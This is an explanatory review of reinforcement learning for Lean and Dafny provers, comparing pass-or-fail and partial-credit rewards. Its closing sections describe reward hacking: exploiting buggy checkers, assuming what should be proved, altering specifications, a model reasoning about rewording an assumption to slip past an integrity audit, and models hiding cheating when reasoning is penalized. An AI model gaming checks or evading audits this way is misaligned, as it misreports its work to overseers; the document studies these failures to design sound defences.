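AlphaProof builds a proof one tactic at a time. Its network suggests tactics and estimates how many steps remain, and a search program uses both to decide which partial proofs to explore. The reward is −1 for every tactic, so shorter proofs score higher. If a tactic splits the goal into parts, only the longest branch counts. The earlier Lean proof of "q and p" has three tactics but scores −2, because `apply And.intro` creates two branches of one tactic each and only one of them counts.

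This is not strictly a pass-or-fail reward, but Lean's checks still determine what the network learns from. The training program discards failed searches and trains the network to predict the tactics in successful proofs and disproofs, much as RLVF keeps only accepted transcripts. By the end of training, AlphaProof could solve about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 steps of search. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with far more search.

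### Training on variants of one theorem

Some theorems remain out of reach after all this training. For these, AlphaProof continues to learn while it works on the problem, a technique that Hubert and colleagues call test-time reinforcement learning. They proceed as follows:

1. A language model writes variants of the target theorem, such as special cases, generalizations and possible lemmas. Its prompt includes examples from a set of 791 pairs of problems and variants.
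2. The program discards variants that are not valid Lean statements, and uses promising ones as the starting point for further variants, for up to 15 rounds. This gives hundreds of thousands of variants per theorem.
3. A copy of the trained prover goes through the same reinforcement learning as before, but only on the target and its variants.
4. When the prover finds a proof of the target, work on it stops.

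The variants address the problem of sparse rewards. The prover almost never proves the target, but it sometimes proves some of the variants, and what it learns from them may raise its chance of proving the target.

The results below cover past IMO problems, except geometry, and a held-out part of PutnamBench, a collection of formal statements of problems from the Putnam competition for undergraduates.

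| Method | Computation per problem | IMO problems | Putnam problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search only | 2 TPU-minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search only | 12 TPU-hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants | 50 TPU-days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants | 500 TPU-days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

The last row uses 1,000 times as much computation as the second. The table has no search-only result with 500 TPU-days, so we can't tell from it how much of the gain comes from learning rather than the extra computation. But Hubert and colleagues report that longer search alone brings smaller gains.

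At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof proved three of the five non-geometry problems, including the hardest problem of the competition, which only five human contestants solved. It trained for two to three days on variants of each of these three problems. It failed on both combinatorics problems. Together with a separate geometry system, it scored 28 of 42 points, which is silver-medal level.

### Breaking a theorem into lemmas

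Suppose a theorem needs five lemmas, and the model proves each with probability 1/4. If the successes are independent, it proves all five in one attempt with probability (1/4)^5, or about 0.001, and fewer than 1% of groups of 8 give a signal. If each lemma counts as a separate problem with p = 1/4, about 90% of groups do. The reward for each lemma is still pass-or-fail. (A reward for partial progress on an unfinished proof is a different remedy, and the next section takes it up.)

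The hard part is finding the lemmas. Lean can check that an outline's unproved lemmas would imply the theorem, but not whether the lemmas are true or easier to prove than the theorem. A model could restate the whole theorem as its only lemma, and Lean would accept the outline. The ByteDance team therefore trained a separate model to write outlines and rewarded it only when an outline had at least three lemmas, passed Lean's check, and scored at least 0.7 from a language model that judged its quality. The judge assesses whether each lemma is true and how much easier the lemmas are than the theorem. This makes the reward depend partly on a learned verifier, but the judge's mistakes can't make Lean accept a false theorem, because Lean still checks the proof of every lemma before it accepts the whole proof.

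To prove a theorem, one model writes a proof in ordinary language, a second turns it into an outline of lemmas, and the Lean prover tries to prove or disprove each lemma. The system breaks down any lemma the prover can't settle and revises the outline if the prover disproves one. The prover alone solved 359 of the 660 problems then in PutnamBench, and the full system solved 580. The full system also used more computation, so its advantage doesn't come from the lemmas alone. Lemmas can also supply training data, and Ji and colleagues credit DeepSeek-Prover-V2 with showing that breaking theorems into subgoals is an efficient way to generate synthetic data.

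### GRPO tends to reinforce proofs that were already likely

Even when a group contains successes, GRPO may not make the best use of them. He and colleagues trained DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 with GRPO on about 9,600 theorems. The trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts per theorem, but its advantage shrank as the number of attempts grew, and with many attempts it did worse.

If a model proves a theorem with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^N. Suppose training multiplies p by 1.2, roughly what one GRPO update permits in one analysis. For a theorem with p = 1/2, the chance of success in one attempt rises from 50% to 60%, but in 512 attempts it was already almost 100%. For a theorem with p = 1/512, the chance in 512 attempts rises from about 63% to 70%. So a prover that gets hundreds of attempts per theorem improves mainly by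 raising its success rate on theorems it rarely proves.

He and colleagues found that GRPO rarely increases the probability of correct proofs that the model was unlikely to write. They ranked the 32 attempts at each theorem by how likely the original model was to write them, then checked which correct proofs became more likely after training. The highest-ranked correct proofs usually did, but the lowest-ranked almost never did, a pattern they call rank bias. The GRPO formula gives every correct proof among the 32 the same advantage, so they suspect that the bias comes from the optimizer, which turns advantages into changes in the model's parameters.

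Their correction, the unlikeliness reward, reduces the reward for correct proofs that were already likely:

reward = verdict × (1 − 0.25 × (G − rank) / G)

The verdict is 1 or 0, and the most likely attempt has rank 1. In the earlier example, two of eight attempts succeeded, and each success got an advantage of 1.73. If those successes are the most likely and least likely of the eight attempts, they now earn rewards of 0.78 and 1, and their advantages become 1.43 and 2.00. Failed attempts still earn 0, and the training program still skips groups in which every attempt succeeds or every attempt fails.

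Training can make a correct proof less likely, although He and colleagues write that Lean's verdict still determines whether an attempt becomes more or less likely. If 31 of 32 attempts succeed and the least likely one fails, the most likely proof gets a reward of 0.76, below the group mean of 0.85, so training pushes the model away from a correct proof. This side effect of the formula probably does little harm on a theorem that the model almost always proves, and it may even add variety.

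The correction helped modestly. In one pass through the 9,600 training theorems, with 32 attempts at each, the original model solved 7,707, ordinary GRPO solved 7,860 and the best version with the correction solved 8,065. That version also used two update steps per batch and a stronger penalty for drifting from the original model. Extra update steps alone brought much of the gain, but they slowed training. In a larger run, the corrected model solved 50.6% of miniF2F with 128 attempts per theorem, about level with the 51.2% of DeepSeek's own GRPO-trained prover and slightly above the 49.2% of the model before reinforcement learning. He and colleagues tested short proofs without long reasoning and leave open whether the correction would help models that reason at length.

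### How strong Lean-trained provers are now

miniF2F no longer separates the strongest systems. Mistral AI's *Leanstral 1.5* (2026) reports that the company's open prover solves all of it. The benchmark is still useful for small models. Reaper-1, which Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Reap*, trained by imitation and then by reinforcement learning with search, has only 1.7 billion parameters and solves 79.9% of the test problems at pass@32.

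Leanstral 1.5 has one of the more fully described training recipes of 2026. According to *AIProver* (2026), which compares its own system with Leanstral, Mistral first trained an existing model on 6.5 billion tokens of Lean. It then trained the model to imitate records of agents working on Lean code, leaving out those in which the agent declared success without compiling its proof. Finally, it used reinforcement learning in two settings. In one, the model proves or disproves a statement over several rounds, with Lean's errors after each. In the other, it works on files like a programmer, for example to complete unfinished proofs. The rewards came from Lean's checks, and one setting also gave a partial reward for including a block of reasoning.

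With eight attempts per problem, the model solved 44 PutnamBench problems when each attempt could use up to 50,000 tokens, and 587 when each could use up to four million. Mistral puts the cost at about $4 per problem, compared with an estimated $300 or more for Seed-Prover 1.5.

The table adds results from FATE, a benchmark of algebra problems. FATE-H has 100 problems at graduate level, and FATE-X has 100 at the level of doctoral qualifying exams or beyond. The systems used very different amounts of computation, so small differences in their scores mean little.

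| System | PutnamBench | FATE-H | FATE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goedel-Prover-V2, 32 billion parameters | 86 of 660 | 2 | 0 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, prover alone | 359 of 660 | 57 | 10 |
| Seed-Prover 1.5, with lemma outlines | 580 of 660 | 80 | 33 |
| Leanstral 1.5 | 587 of 672 | 87 | 34 |
| h1 with DeepSeek V4 Flash | 598 of 672 | – | 43 |
| h1 with GPT-5.5 | 670 of 672 | – | – |
| h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol | – | – | 90 |

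The last three rows are general-purpose models. *h1* (Moalla, Rammal and colleagues, 2026) runs them, without further training, in a simple loop in which the model edits a Lean file, sees the errors after every edit, and continues until a checker accepts the proof or it reaches a spending limit. Even the inexpensive DeepSeek V4 Flash, at an estimated $1.08 per PutnamBench problem, did better than Leanstral on the two benchmarks where the table has results for both models. *Numina Fuse* (2026) lists several systems that had reported solving all 672 PutnamBench problems by the end of September 2026.

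Moalla and colleagues could not measure how much of these benchmarks the general models had seen in training. But h1 with GPT-5.6 Sol also proved all six problems of the 2026 IMO, which took place too late to be in its training data, and settled eight problems from a list of open conjectures. Familiarity with the benchmarks therefore can't fully explain the general models' results.

### What the proofs of famous conjectures don't reveal

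These results and the Riemann hypothesis proof don't establish that training with Lean rewards works. Moalla and colleagues describe most frontier models as black boxes, and the companies have mostly not disclosed how they trained the models behind such proofs. Lean can check a proof, or help a model find one, without having supplied a reward in training. The general models may have learned from Lean's verdicts, from rewards for answers to ordinary mathematics problems, or from both, and we can't tell which from the scores.

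A pass-or-fail verdict can turn a model's occasional successes into frequent ones, as ByteDance's rise from about 50% to nearly 90% shows. This doesn't require human-written proofs of the training theorems, but the model needs some successes to start with. AlphaProof, Seed-Prover 1.5, Leanstral 1.5, Leanabell-Prover-V2 and Reaper-1 all imitated existing proofs before they learned from rewards. According to *A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms*, an earlier self-play system, Minimo, learns from scratch by searching for proofs of conjectures that it generates itself. Imitation is therefore the usual way to get the first successes, but sufficiently easy theorems can also provide them.

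## Do rewards for partial proofs work better than pass-or-fail rewards?

Rewards for partial proofs can work better than pass-or-fail rewards, but the gain is large on some tasks and tiny on others, and badly designed partial credit does worse. Partial credit should matter most when every attempt in a group fails, because GRPO then learns nothing from pass-or-fail rewards. The failed attempts can still be ranked using the checker's diagnostics. Lean reports the location of each error in a proof, and Dafny reports which proof obligations it could not prove.

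### Scoring each tactic of a Lean proof

Kim and Yun score every tactic in a proof. If Lean accepts the whole proof, each tactic scores 1. Otherwise, the tactics before the first error score −0.05, and the faulty tactic and everything after it score −0.1. They call this last rule first-error propagation. A language model writes a proof from beginning to end, so whatever follows an error continues from a broken proof. When Kim and Yun dropped the rule, their results fell by 0.7 to 1.2 percentage points. The rule can still penalize correct tactics, because Lean proofs branch and a mistake in one branch does not invalidate a separate one.

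The tactic scores supplement the verdict on the whole proof. Every token still gets the usual GRPO advantage, and the first token of each tactic gets an extra amount:

extra = tactic score − mean pass-or-fail reward of the group

The first token usually names the tactic, such as `apply` or `exact`, and so determines what kind of step comes next. Kim and Yun also tried spreading the extra amount over all the tactic's tokens and putting it on the last one, but both did worse.

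Suppose a model attempts the earlier Lean proof of "q and p" but wrongly writes the last line as `exact hq`. Kim and Yun use groups of four attempts. If only one of the other three attempts succeeds, the group's mean reward is 0.25 and each failed proof has an ordinary advantage of −0.58.

| Line | Score | Extra | Advantage of its first token |
|---|---|---|---|
| `apply And.intro` | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
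| `exact hq` | −0.05 | −0.30 | −0.88 |
| `exact hq` (wrong) | −0.10 | −0.35 | −0.93 |

Training still pushes the model away from the two sound lines, only slightly less than from the faulty one. If all four attempts fail, the ordinary advantages are zero and the extras give only a weak signal, −0.05 for each sound line and −0.10 for the faulty one.

Kim and Yun trained STP-Lean, the seven-billion-parameter prover from the self-play project, on 10,000 examples for about a day. The table shows the share of problems solved within 32 or 64 attempts on miniF2F and ProofNet, a benchmark of undergraduate mathematics.

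| Training | miniF2F, 32 | miniF2F, 64 | ProofNet, 32 | ProofNet, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (STP-Lean) | 55.9% | 56.7% | 17.2% | 19.1% |
| Pass-or-fail only | 55.7% | 57.9% | 17.4% | 19.0% |
| With tactic scores | 57.1% | 59.2% | 18.6% | 19.0% |
| With −0.1 for every tactic of a failed proof | 57.7% | 58.7% | 17.6% | 18.1% |

Tactic scores beat pass-or-fail rewards by 1.4 and 1.3 percentage points on miniF2F, each about three of the 244 test problems. On ProofNet, the gain was 1.2 points with 32 attempts and zero with 64. With a second model, based on DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5, the gains were between 0.4 and 1.0 points. Many of these differences are about as large as the variation Kim and Yun report between repeated measurements.

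The last row weakens the case further. In that version, every tactic of a failed proof scores −0.1, so Lean's verdicts on individual tactics don't affect training. It still kept most of the gain on miniF2F and came out ahead with 32 attempts. Much of the benefit there may therefore come from the extra weight on the first token of each tactic rather than from the diagnostics. On ProofNet, the diagnostics seem to add about a point.

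Lean can check that a step is valid, but not that it is useful. On a problem from the 2019 IMO, the trained model substituted nine pairs of numbers into an equation about an unknown function, simplified the results, and called `omega`, a tactic for linear arithmetic with whole numbers. `omega` can't handle a goal about an unknown function, so the proof failed there. The earlier lines made no progress toward a proof, but they got the lighter penalty because Lean found no errors in them.

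### Scoring a program by its proof obligations

Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code*, score whole programs instead of steps. Their models work with a live verifier, either Dafny or the Python verifier Nagini. In each attempt, the model has up to 20 turns to run the verifier, read the errors, revise the program and submit it. In the first of two tasks, annotation repair, the model gets a correct program and its specification and must write the loop invariants and other proof annotations. In the second, code generation, it gets only the specification and must write both the program and its proof.

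The score is built on the obligation ratio, the weighted share of proof obligations that the program meets. Obligations fall into five categories: postconditions (what an `ensures` line promises), preconditions, safety (such as staying within the bounds of an array), loop invariants and termination. For each category c, let N be the number of obligations and e the number of failures that the verifier reports:

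r_c = max(0, N − e) / N

obligation ratio = (sum of w_c × r_c) / (sum of w_c)

Here w_c is the category's weight, and the sums cover only the categories that the problem uses. In code generation the weights are 1 for postconditions, 0.5 for preconditions and safety, and 0.25 for invariants and termination.

One of their examples is a method that searches an array for a value x and returns a position i. It has three postconditions:

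- i is between 0 and the length of the array.
- If i is less than the length, the element at i is x.
- No element before i is x.

Suppose the problem also has some safety and termination obligations, and that a program meets all of them but fails the third postcondition. Its ratio is

(1 × 2/3 + 0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25) = 1.417 / 1.75 ≈ 0.81

The weights limit the credit for easy obligations. A program that failed all three postconditions would get 0.43 with these weights and 0.67 with equal ones. But a program that scores 0.81 may not be nearly right. A method that always returns the length of the array meets the first two postconditions without searching for anything, and a correct search whose invariants are too weak to prove the third postcondition would score no higher.

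Ma and colleagues count the obligations from the program supplied with the problem, before the model's attempt begins. Otherwise a model could raise its score by adding trivial obligations, such as a loop invariant of just `true`. They also give 0 to a program that doesn't compile, because the verifier reports no failed obligations for it and the formula would otherwise give it full marks.

For annotation repair, they add hidden probes, which are annotations from a reference proof that the model never sees. The scoring program inserts each probe into the model's program as an assertion, and the verifier tries to prove it from the model's own annotations. In the earlier `Double` example, the reference proof has the invariants i ≤ n and d = 2i. If the model writes only d = 2i, the postcondition fails, and the score without probes would be 0. With probes, d = 2i passes and i ≤ n fails. Annotation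 repair gives invariants a weight of 1 and postconditions 0.5, so if the probes count as invariants, the ratio is (1 × 1/2 + 0.5 × 0) / 1.5, or about 0.33.

A probe has to be inserted as an assertion, not as another loop invariant. When a verifier checks that an invariant survives a pass through the loop, it assumes that all the loop's invariants held at the start of the pass. If the probe were one of them, that assumption would help to prove the probe. Ma and colleagues tested this on programs with only meaningless invariants. Most probes passed when inserted as invariants, and about a third as many passed when inserted as assertions.

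The final score is the obligation ratio plus a bonus of 2 if the verifier accepts the whole program. A complete proof therefore scores 3 and an honest partial one between 0 and 1. (Heavy penalties apply to programs that change the specification or assume what they should prove.)

### Dense against pass-or-fail under the same conditions

Ma and colleagues compared this reward with a pass-or-fail reward on DafnyBench, a collection of human-written Dafny programs. Both runs used the same 35-billion-parameter model, environment, settings and number of training steps. They also trained the model to imitate the benchmark's reference solutions. The table shows the share of held-out problems on which the verifier accepted the result.

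| Training | Code generation | Annotation repair |
|---|---|---|
| None | 66.1% | 67.4% |
| Imitation of reference solutions | 53.2% | 60.9% |
| Pass-or-fail reward | 71.0% | 75.2% |
| Dense reward | 93.5% | 76.7% |

The held-out sets have only 124 problems for code generation and 129 for annotation repair, so the dense reward leads by 28 problems in code generation and 2 in annotation repair.

Ma and colleagues also chose the best checkpoint by its score on these problems. They tested each model every five steps, and the main 35B runs lasted 110 to 185 steps, so each reported figure is the highest of some 20 to 40 scores. This inflates the figures for all the trained models and makes a difference of two problems meaningless. It can't plausibly explain a difference of 28, especially since they chose the pass-or-fail run's checkpoint the same way. On HumanEval-Dafny, a benchmark they didn't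 use for training or for choosing the checkpoint, the dense-reward model's success rate on code generation rose from 67.9% to 92.4%. That result confirms that the training worked, but they didn't test the pass-or-fail model on this benchmark.

Imitation did worse than no training. The reference solutions show finished proofs but not what to try after the verifier rejects one, and the models spend most of a long attempt responding to rejections. Imitation did far better on the divisor task, where the examples were unlimited and showed every step. Here the model had 626 training programs for code generation and saw only the end result.

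Ma and colleagues attribute the wide gap in code generation to groups in which every attempt fails. In their account, a program with its proof can go wrong in many ways, and the obligation ratio can separate near misses from hopeless attempts. This is plausible, but the untrained model succeeded about equally often on both tasks (66.1% and 67.4%), so a lower success rate can't be the whole explanation. The number of such groups also depends on how the successes are spread across problems. If the model had a two-thirds chance on every problem, about 96% of groups of eight would contain both successes and failures, and pass-or-fail rewards would work well. If it always solved two thirds of the problems and never solved the rest, no group would contain both. The paper doesn't report success rates for individual problems, so we can't tell how close code generation is to the second case.

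The dense reward also has less to add in annotation repair, because Ma and colleagues discard any probe that the verifier can prove without the model's help. This filter removes about two thirds of the reference annotations in DafnyBench and leaves most problems with no probes. Partial credit then comes only from the few obligations that remain unproved without annotations. Code generation also gives the model more freedom, since it can write a program that is easy to prove instead of having to prove one it was given.

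### The frozen proof specialist

Most base models are much better at writing code than at proving it correct. Ma and colleagues therefore train a copy of the model on annotation repair alone, freeze it, and use it as a proof specialist during code generation. The environment scores each submission both as written and with the specialist's annotations, then keeps the higher score, so a bad suggestion can't lower the score.

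The specialist raised the result on DafnyBench from 88.7% to 93.5%, or from 110 problems to 116. Even without it, the dense reward did far better than the pass-or-fail run, which had its own specialist and reached 71.0%. In 165 of 1,589 held-out attempts, the verifier rejected the model's own program but accepted the specialist's version. The specialist has to be good enough to help, and at 1.7 billion parameters, the runs with and without it were indistinguishable.

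The model doesn't seem to have come to rely on the specialist. It wrote about as many lines of proof per program with the specialist (7.00) as without it (7.11).

### Which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged?

Partial credit should make learning easier without changing which policy is best. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out when extra rewards are safe in this sense. Assign to each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, and give the learner an extra reward for each move from a state s to the next state s′:

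extra = γ × Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount factor γ makes later rewards count for less. Extra rewards of this form don't change which policy is best, whatever numbers we choose for Φ. Ng and colleagues also proved that extra rewards of any other form can make a worse policy the best one, unless we know more about the task.

*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (Bahrpeyma, 2026) recounts the standard warning about rewarding partial progress, a 1998 experiment by Randløv and Alstrøm. They trained a program to ride a simulated bicycle to a goal and rewarded it for progress along the way. It learned to ride in circles, collecting the progress reward repeatedly. With potentials, it would gain nothing by circling, because riding away from the goal would subtract as much reward as riding toward it had added.

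To see why potentials are safe, take γ = 1 and add up the extra rewards over a whole attempt. Every potential in the middle appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so the sum is

Φ(last state) − Φ(first state)

*Calculus on MDPs* (2022) gives the general version with γ. *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) explains that the potential must be zero in every state where an attempt can end. Otherwise, the potential of the last state could favour one policy over another. The potential of the first state can't do this because every attempt starts there.

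This means that a failed proof earns no partial credit overall. Suppose the potential is the share of obligations met so far, and the model meets one of three obligations, then a second, then stops. It earns 1/3 for each, then loses 2/3 when the attempt ends and the potential drops to zero. The total is the same as if it had met none. *Exploiting Multiple Abstractions in Episodic RL via Reward Shaping* (2023) likewise concludes that, in any task that gives a reward only for reaching a goal, all attempts that miss the goal have equal returns.

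GRPO computes its advantages only from the total reward of each attempt. Safe extra rewards would shift every total in a group by the same amount, so the advantages would be the same as under pass-or-fail rewards. Such rewards could help only a method that credits individual steps. Any whole-attempt reward that lets GRPO rank failed attempts therefore lacks the guarantee.

The obligation ratio fails the test for this reason. An attempt that ends with a ratio of 0.81 keeps its 0.81.

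Kim and Yun's tactic scores also fail this test, although they go to individual steps. Each tactic in an accepted proof scores 1, so if the scores were added up, three tactics would earn 3 and thirty would earn 30. Padding a proof with harmless steps would then raise the reward, just as riding in circles did. Kim and Yun don't add the scores up, but training still makes the first token of every extra tactic in an accepted proof more likely, unless the whole group succeeded. Padding a failed proof doesn't help, because its scores are negative. The average proof length stayed stable in their training.

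Kim and Yun interpret their scores in terms of potentials, computed backwards from zero at the end of each proof, but any list of scores can be interpreted this way. An accepted proof with three tactics would need a starting potential of −3, and the flawed proof above would need 0.2. Both proofs start from the same state, and the theorem requires a single potential for that state. Kim and Yun do not claim any guarantee.

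### Settling for partial credit

The guarantee matters because a model that earns partial credit may stop trying for a full proof. Suppose that a complete proof scores 3, that a failed try at one scores 0.2, and that the model can instead write a safe partial answer that always scores 0.9. If a try succeeds with probability p, it is worth

3p + 0.2 × (1 − p)

The expected reward for attempting a full proof exceeds the 0.9 for the safe partial answer only if p, the model's chance of success, is above 0.25. When p is lower, the reward favours the partial answer, and training will move the model toward it. Under pass-or-fail, the partial answer would earn nothing, so any chance of a full proof would be worth taking.

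The bonus for a complete proof controls the size of this effect. Without it, a complete proof would score 1, and the model would need an 87.5% chance of success to justify attempting one. With a bonus of 9, it would need only about 7%. But a very large bonus makes the score differences between failed attempts negligible in any group that contains a success.

Ma and colleagues' environment reduces the risk in another way, by scoring each attempt on its best submission. The model can submit the safe answer for a reward of 0.9, then spend its remaining turns on a full proof. If the proof fails, the model keeps the 0.9 and loses only those turns. The training records show no sign that the model settled for the safe answer. On code generation, it submitted again after a failed first submission in 87.6% of cases early in training and 99.4% late in training. The share of those attempts that ended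 in a verified program rose from 38.2% to 53.7%.

Ma and colleagues first tried the same reward with a different training method, in which a second network predicts the reward. The training reward went up, but the share of verified programs went down. They concluded that the second network had learned to predict the large penalties, which are easy to spot from a program's surface features, but not the obligation ratio. The model then learned mostly to avoid penalties.

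### When partial credit ranks failures badly

GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the group's standard deviation, so small differences between failed attempts can have a large effect on training. Suppose eight attempts fail, seven with a score of 0.80 and one with 0.81. The mean is 0.80125 and the standard deviation is 0.0033, so the attempt with 0.81 gets an advantage of +2.65, the same as a single accepted proof among eight would get under pass-or-fail rewards. This is useful if the extra 0.01 reflects real progress, but if it comes from something trivial, training reinforces that as strongly as it would an accepted proof. Kim and Yun don't divide their tactic scores by the standard deviation, so a difference of 0.05 stays small.

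*Physics-R1* (2026), which trains models on physics olympiad problems, recommends a pass-or-fail reward over a dense reward with five components. Among wrong answers, the dense reward favoured those with the right mathematical formatting, which a model can produce without solving the problem. The model trained with it also did worse on open-ended questions.

The same problem arises when models write code against unit tests. *Beyond Binary* (2026) found that rewarding only the share of tests passed worked less well than ordinary GRPO with a pass-or-fail reward, especially on harder benchmarks. Giving harder tests more weight did not fix this. Kim and Yun found something similar in Lean when they trained STP-Lean on tactic scores with no verdict on the whole proof. It solved 56.8% of miniF2F in 64 attempts, compared with 56.7% before training. Ma and colleagues' reward includes a bonus for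 a complete proof, which serves the same purpose as the verdict.

A dense reward also needs enough separate checks to tell attempts apart. *T1* (2026), which trains models on long tasks in a computer terminal, rewards the number of checks passed because complete successes were too rare to learn from. This was possible only because the researchers wrote many checks into each task when they created it. An existing collection of tasks had too few. A formal specification already provides some of these checks, since a verifier splits it into proof obligations.

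Partial credit can't help a model that makes no progress. Ma and colleagues' hardest task was annotation repair on SWE-Proof, a benchmark built from real changes to Python projects, where a typical specification is 117 lines long. The 35-billion-parameter model improved from 3.1% to 68.8%, which they consider their clearest evidence that partial credit works when almost nothing verifies. They report no pass-or-fail run for comparison. The evaluation was also small. Neither percentage is possible with the 58 held-out problems listed in the appendix, but both fit a set of 32, in which each problem is worth about three percentage points. The same reward did not help the models with 1.7 to 14 billion parameters. None got above 3.4%, and all ended at zero.

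## How can a certificate be accepted without establishing what was asked?

A certificate can pass the check and still not establish what people wanted to know. The checker may have a bug, or the proof may assume what it should show. The proof may also be sound while the formal specification does not match what people meant. Each of these gaps makes reward hacking possible.

### Faults in the checker

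Suppose a programmer makes a typo in the checker for the greatest common divisor. The checker should test that the answer divides both numbers, but it tests the first number twice instead. For 252 and 198, it now accepts the answer 252 with the multipliers 1 and 0, because 252 divides itself and 1 × 252 + 0 × 198 = 252. A model trained against this checker could get the full reward on every question by repeating the first number. The programmer might not notice, because the checker still accepts every correct certificate.

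The code around a checker can be faulty too. In the environment that Ma and colleagues built for Dafny and Nagini, code parses the verifier's error messages to compute the reward, so a parsing mistake could cause a failure to be counted as a success. They therefore compare the result with the verifier's summary line and count a program as verified only if the verifier reported it as fully verified. The score ignores what the model writes about its program, so claiming success does not raise it.

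Vaishnavi Sundararajan, a computer scientist at the Indian Institute of Technology Delhi, told The Indian Express that a bug in Lean's kernel could let invalid reasoning through if someone exploited it. Rechecking the proof with an independently written kernel reduces this risk, but less so if the kernels share code or their programmers misread Lean's logic in the same way.

### Proofs that assume what they should show

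Proof languages let people leave gaps on purpose. Someone writing a long Lean proof can put the keyword `sorry` where a lemma's proof should go and return to it later. Dafny has a statement that tells the solver to take a condition as true. In the earlier `Double` method, a programmer could delete both invariants and use this statement after the loop to assume that d = 2n. Dafny would then report no errors, because the assumption is the same as the postcondition.

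Ma and colleagues check every submission for assumptions, for axioms and lemmas stated without proof, and for directives that exclude part of the program from verification. The check ignores comments. It also compares the submission with the code the model started from, so it allows any axiom that the benchmark's author wrote. This matters on SWE-Proof, where the original programs declare an average of one axiom for every two problems.

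The check uses a list of forbidden constructs, and Ma and colleagues acknowledge that it is only as strong as the list for each language. Checking is easier in Lean, which can report every axiom a finished proof depends on. Most mathematics in Lean needs only three standard axioms, and `sorry` appears in the report as an extra one.

One of Ma and colleagues' problems had a specification that no program could meet. The model found that no suitable value existed, then used an assumption to fill the gap in the proof, and the verifier reported that every obligation was proved. The proof check caught the assumption, and the submission received a penalty. On the next turn, the model considered in its written reasoning whether a differently worded assumption would get past the check.

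The model had correctly found that the task was impossible, which was useful to know, but the reward gave no credit for this. AlphaProof's training rewarded such findings by counting a disproof of a false statement as a success. Ma and colleagues also penalize only the submitted program, never the reasoning. They cite Baker and colleagues, who found that penalizing reasoning that reveals cheating teaches models to hide the cheating.

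### Specifications that say the wrong thing

A specification can leave out part of what was asked. If a specification for the greatest common divisor requires only that the answer divide both numbers, a program that always returns 1 meets it. A specification can also be vacuous, meaning that any program meets it. This happens, for example, when a method requires n to be above 10 and below 5, because no input satisfies that requirement.

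Mistranslations can be harder to spot. The statement "some number x satisfies 1/x = 0" is false in ordinary mathematics. But a Lean function must return a value for every input, and Lean's mathematical library, Mathlib, sets 1/0 to 0, so x = 0 proves the statement. Mathematicians call such results junk theorems. They are among Sundararajan's reasons for saying that a Lean proof is "not the final stamp of semantic correctness".

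A model that can edit the specification can make it easier to meet. For example, adding the precondition n = 0 to `Double` would let a method that always returns 0 pass. Ma and colleagues therefore fix the specification before training and compare it with the one in each submission. They compare the parsed content of each clause, so changes to layout, comments or the order of independent clauses make no difference. A submission fails if it weakens a postcondition, strengthens a precondition, drops a clause or narrows a type. The model may add assertions inside the method body, which give it more to prove, but not preconditions, which exclude some inputs.

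### Why a penalty has to outrank the verifier

Ma and colleagues call the two checks together an integrity audit, and its verdict overrides the verifier's. The score of a submission is

score = obligation ratio − 1 × [specification altered] − 3 × [proof assumed] + 2 × [verified honestly]

Each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the obligation ratio again runs from 0 to 1.

| Submission | Obligation ratio | Bonus | Penalty | Score |
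|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete honest proof | 1 | +2 | 0 | 3 |
| Honest partial proof | 0 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 to 1 |
| Altered specification | 0 to 1 | 0 | −1 | −1 to 0 |
| Nothing submitted | – | – | – | −1.5 |
| Assumed proof | 0 to 1 | 0 | −3 | −2 or less |

In annotation repair, a complete, honest proof can score as low as 2 because the verifier can accept a proof that doesn't establish every hidden probe.

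Withholding the bonus matters more than the 1-point penalty. If the audit subtracted the point but still awarded the bonus, a program that verified against an altered specification would score 1 − 1 + 2 = 2, more than any partial proof against the original specification.

GRPO makes this worse. Suppose seven of eight attempts are honest partial proofs that score 0.5, and the eighth alters the specification so that the verifier accepts it. The table shows the advantages under three rules.

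| Rule | Score of the altered attempt | Its advantage | Advantage of each honest attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| No audit | 3 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Subtract 1, keep the bonus | 2 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| Subtract 1, withhold the bonus | 0 | −2.65 | +0.38 |

Subtracting a point from the dishonest attempt's reward without removing the bonus changes nothing, because GRPO gives one attempt that scores above seven equal ones an advantage of +2.65 regardless of the margin. A penalty works here only if it lowers the dishonest attempt's reward below that of the honest ones.

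The score of −1.5 for submitting nothing keeps the model submitting. Early in training most submissions score near zero, and without this term the model increasingly stopped submitting over the first twenty steps. Ma and colleagues describe −1.5 as above any dishonest attempt, but an altered specification scores higher, between −1 and 0. That ordering probably does no harm, because the model can always make an honest attempt, which scores at least 0 even if the program doesn't compile.

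A larger weakness of the penalties is that each attempt keeps its best submission, so a model that has already submitted an honest partial proof risks only some of its turns by then submitting a forbidden construct. The model can also run the audit on its own program before submitting, so it could try different wordings until one passed and then receive the full bonus. Heavier penalties would not prevent this if the list of forbidden constructs is incomplete.

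Tan (2026) used a similar ordering on a smaller scale in an MIT master's thesis, *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference*. A program that verifies earns up to 1, one that compiles but fails verification earns 0.1, and one that doesn't compile earns 0. A program that changes the specification or bypasses verification gets −0.5, the lowest reward apart from an extra penalty for overlong outputs.

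### What the audits catch and what they miss

At the start of training, between 10% and 45% of submissions failed Ma and colleagues' audit, depending on model size. They describe this as the rate at which an untrained model rewrites a specification it was told not to change. Some of these failures may be carelessness, since the model has to write out the specification along with its program. The rate fell in every DafnyBench run. In the 35-billion-parameter runs, it fell to near zero on DafnyBench and to 0.4% on SWE-Proof code generation. These figures count only what the audit can detect, so a proof that used a shortcut missing from the audit's list would pass as honest.

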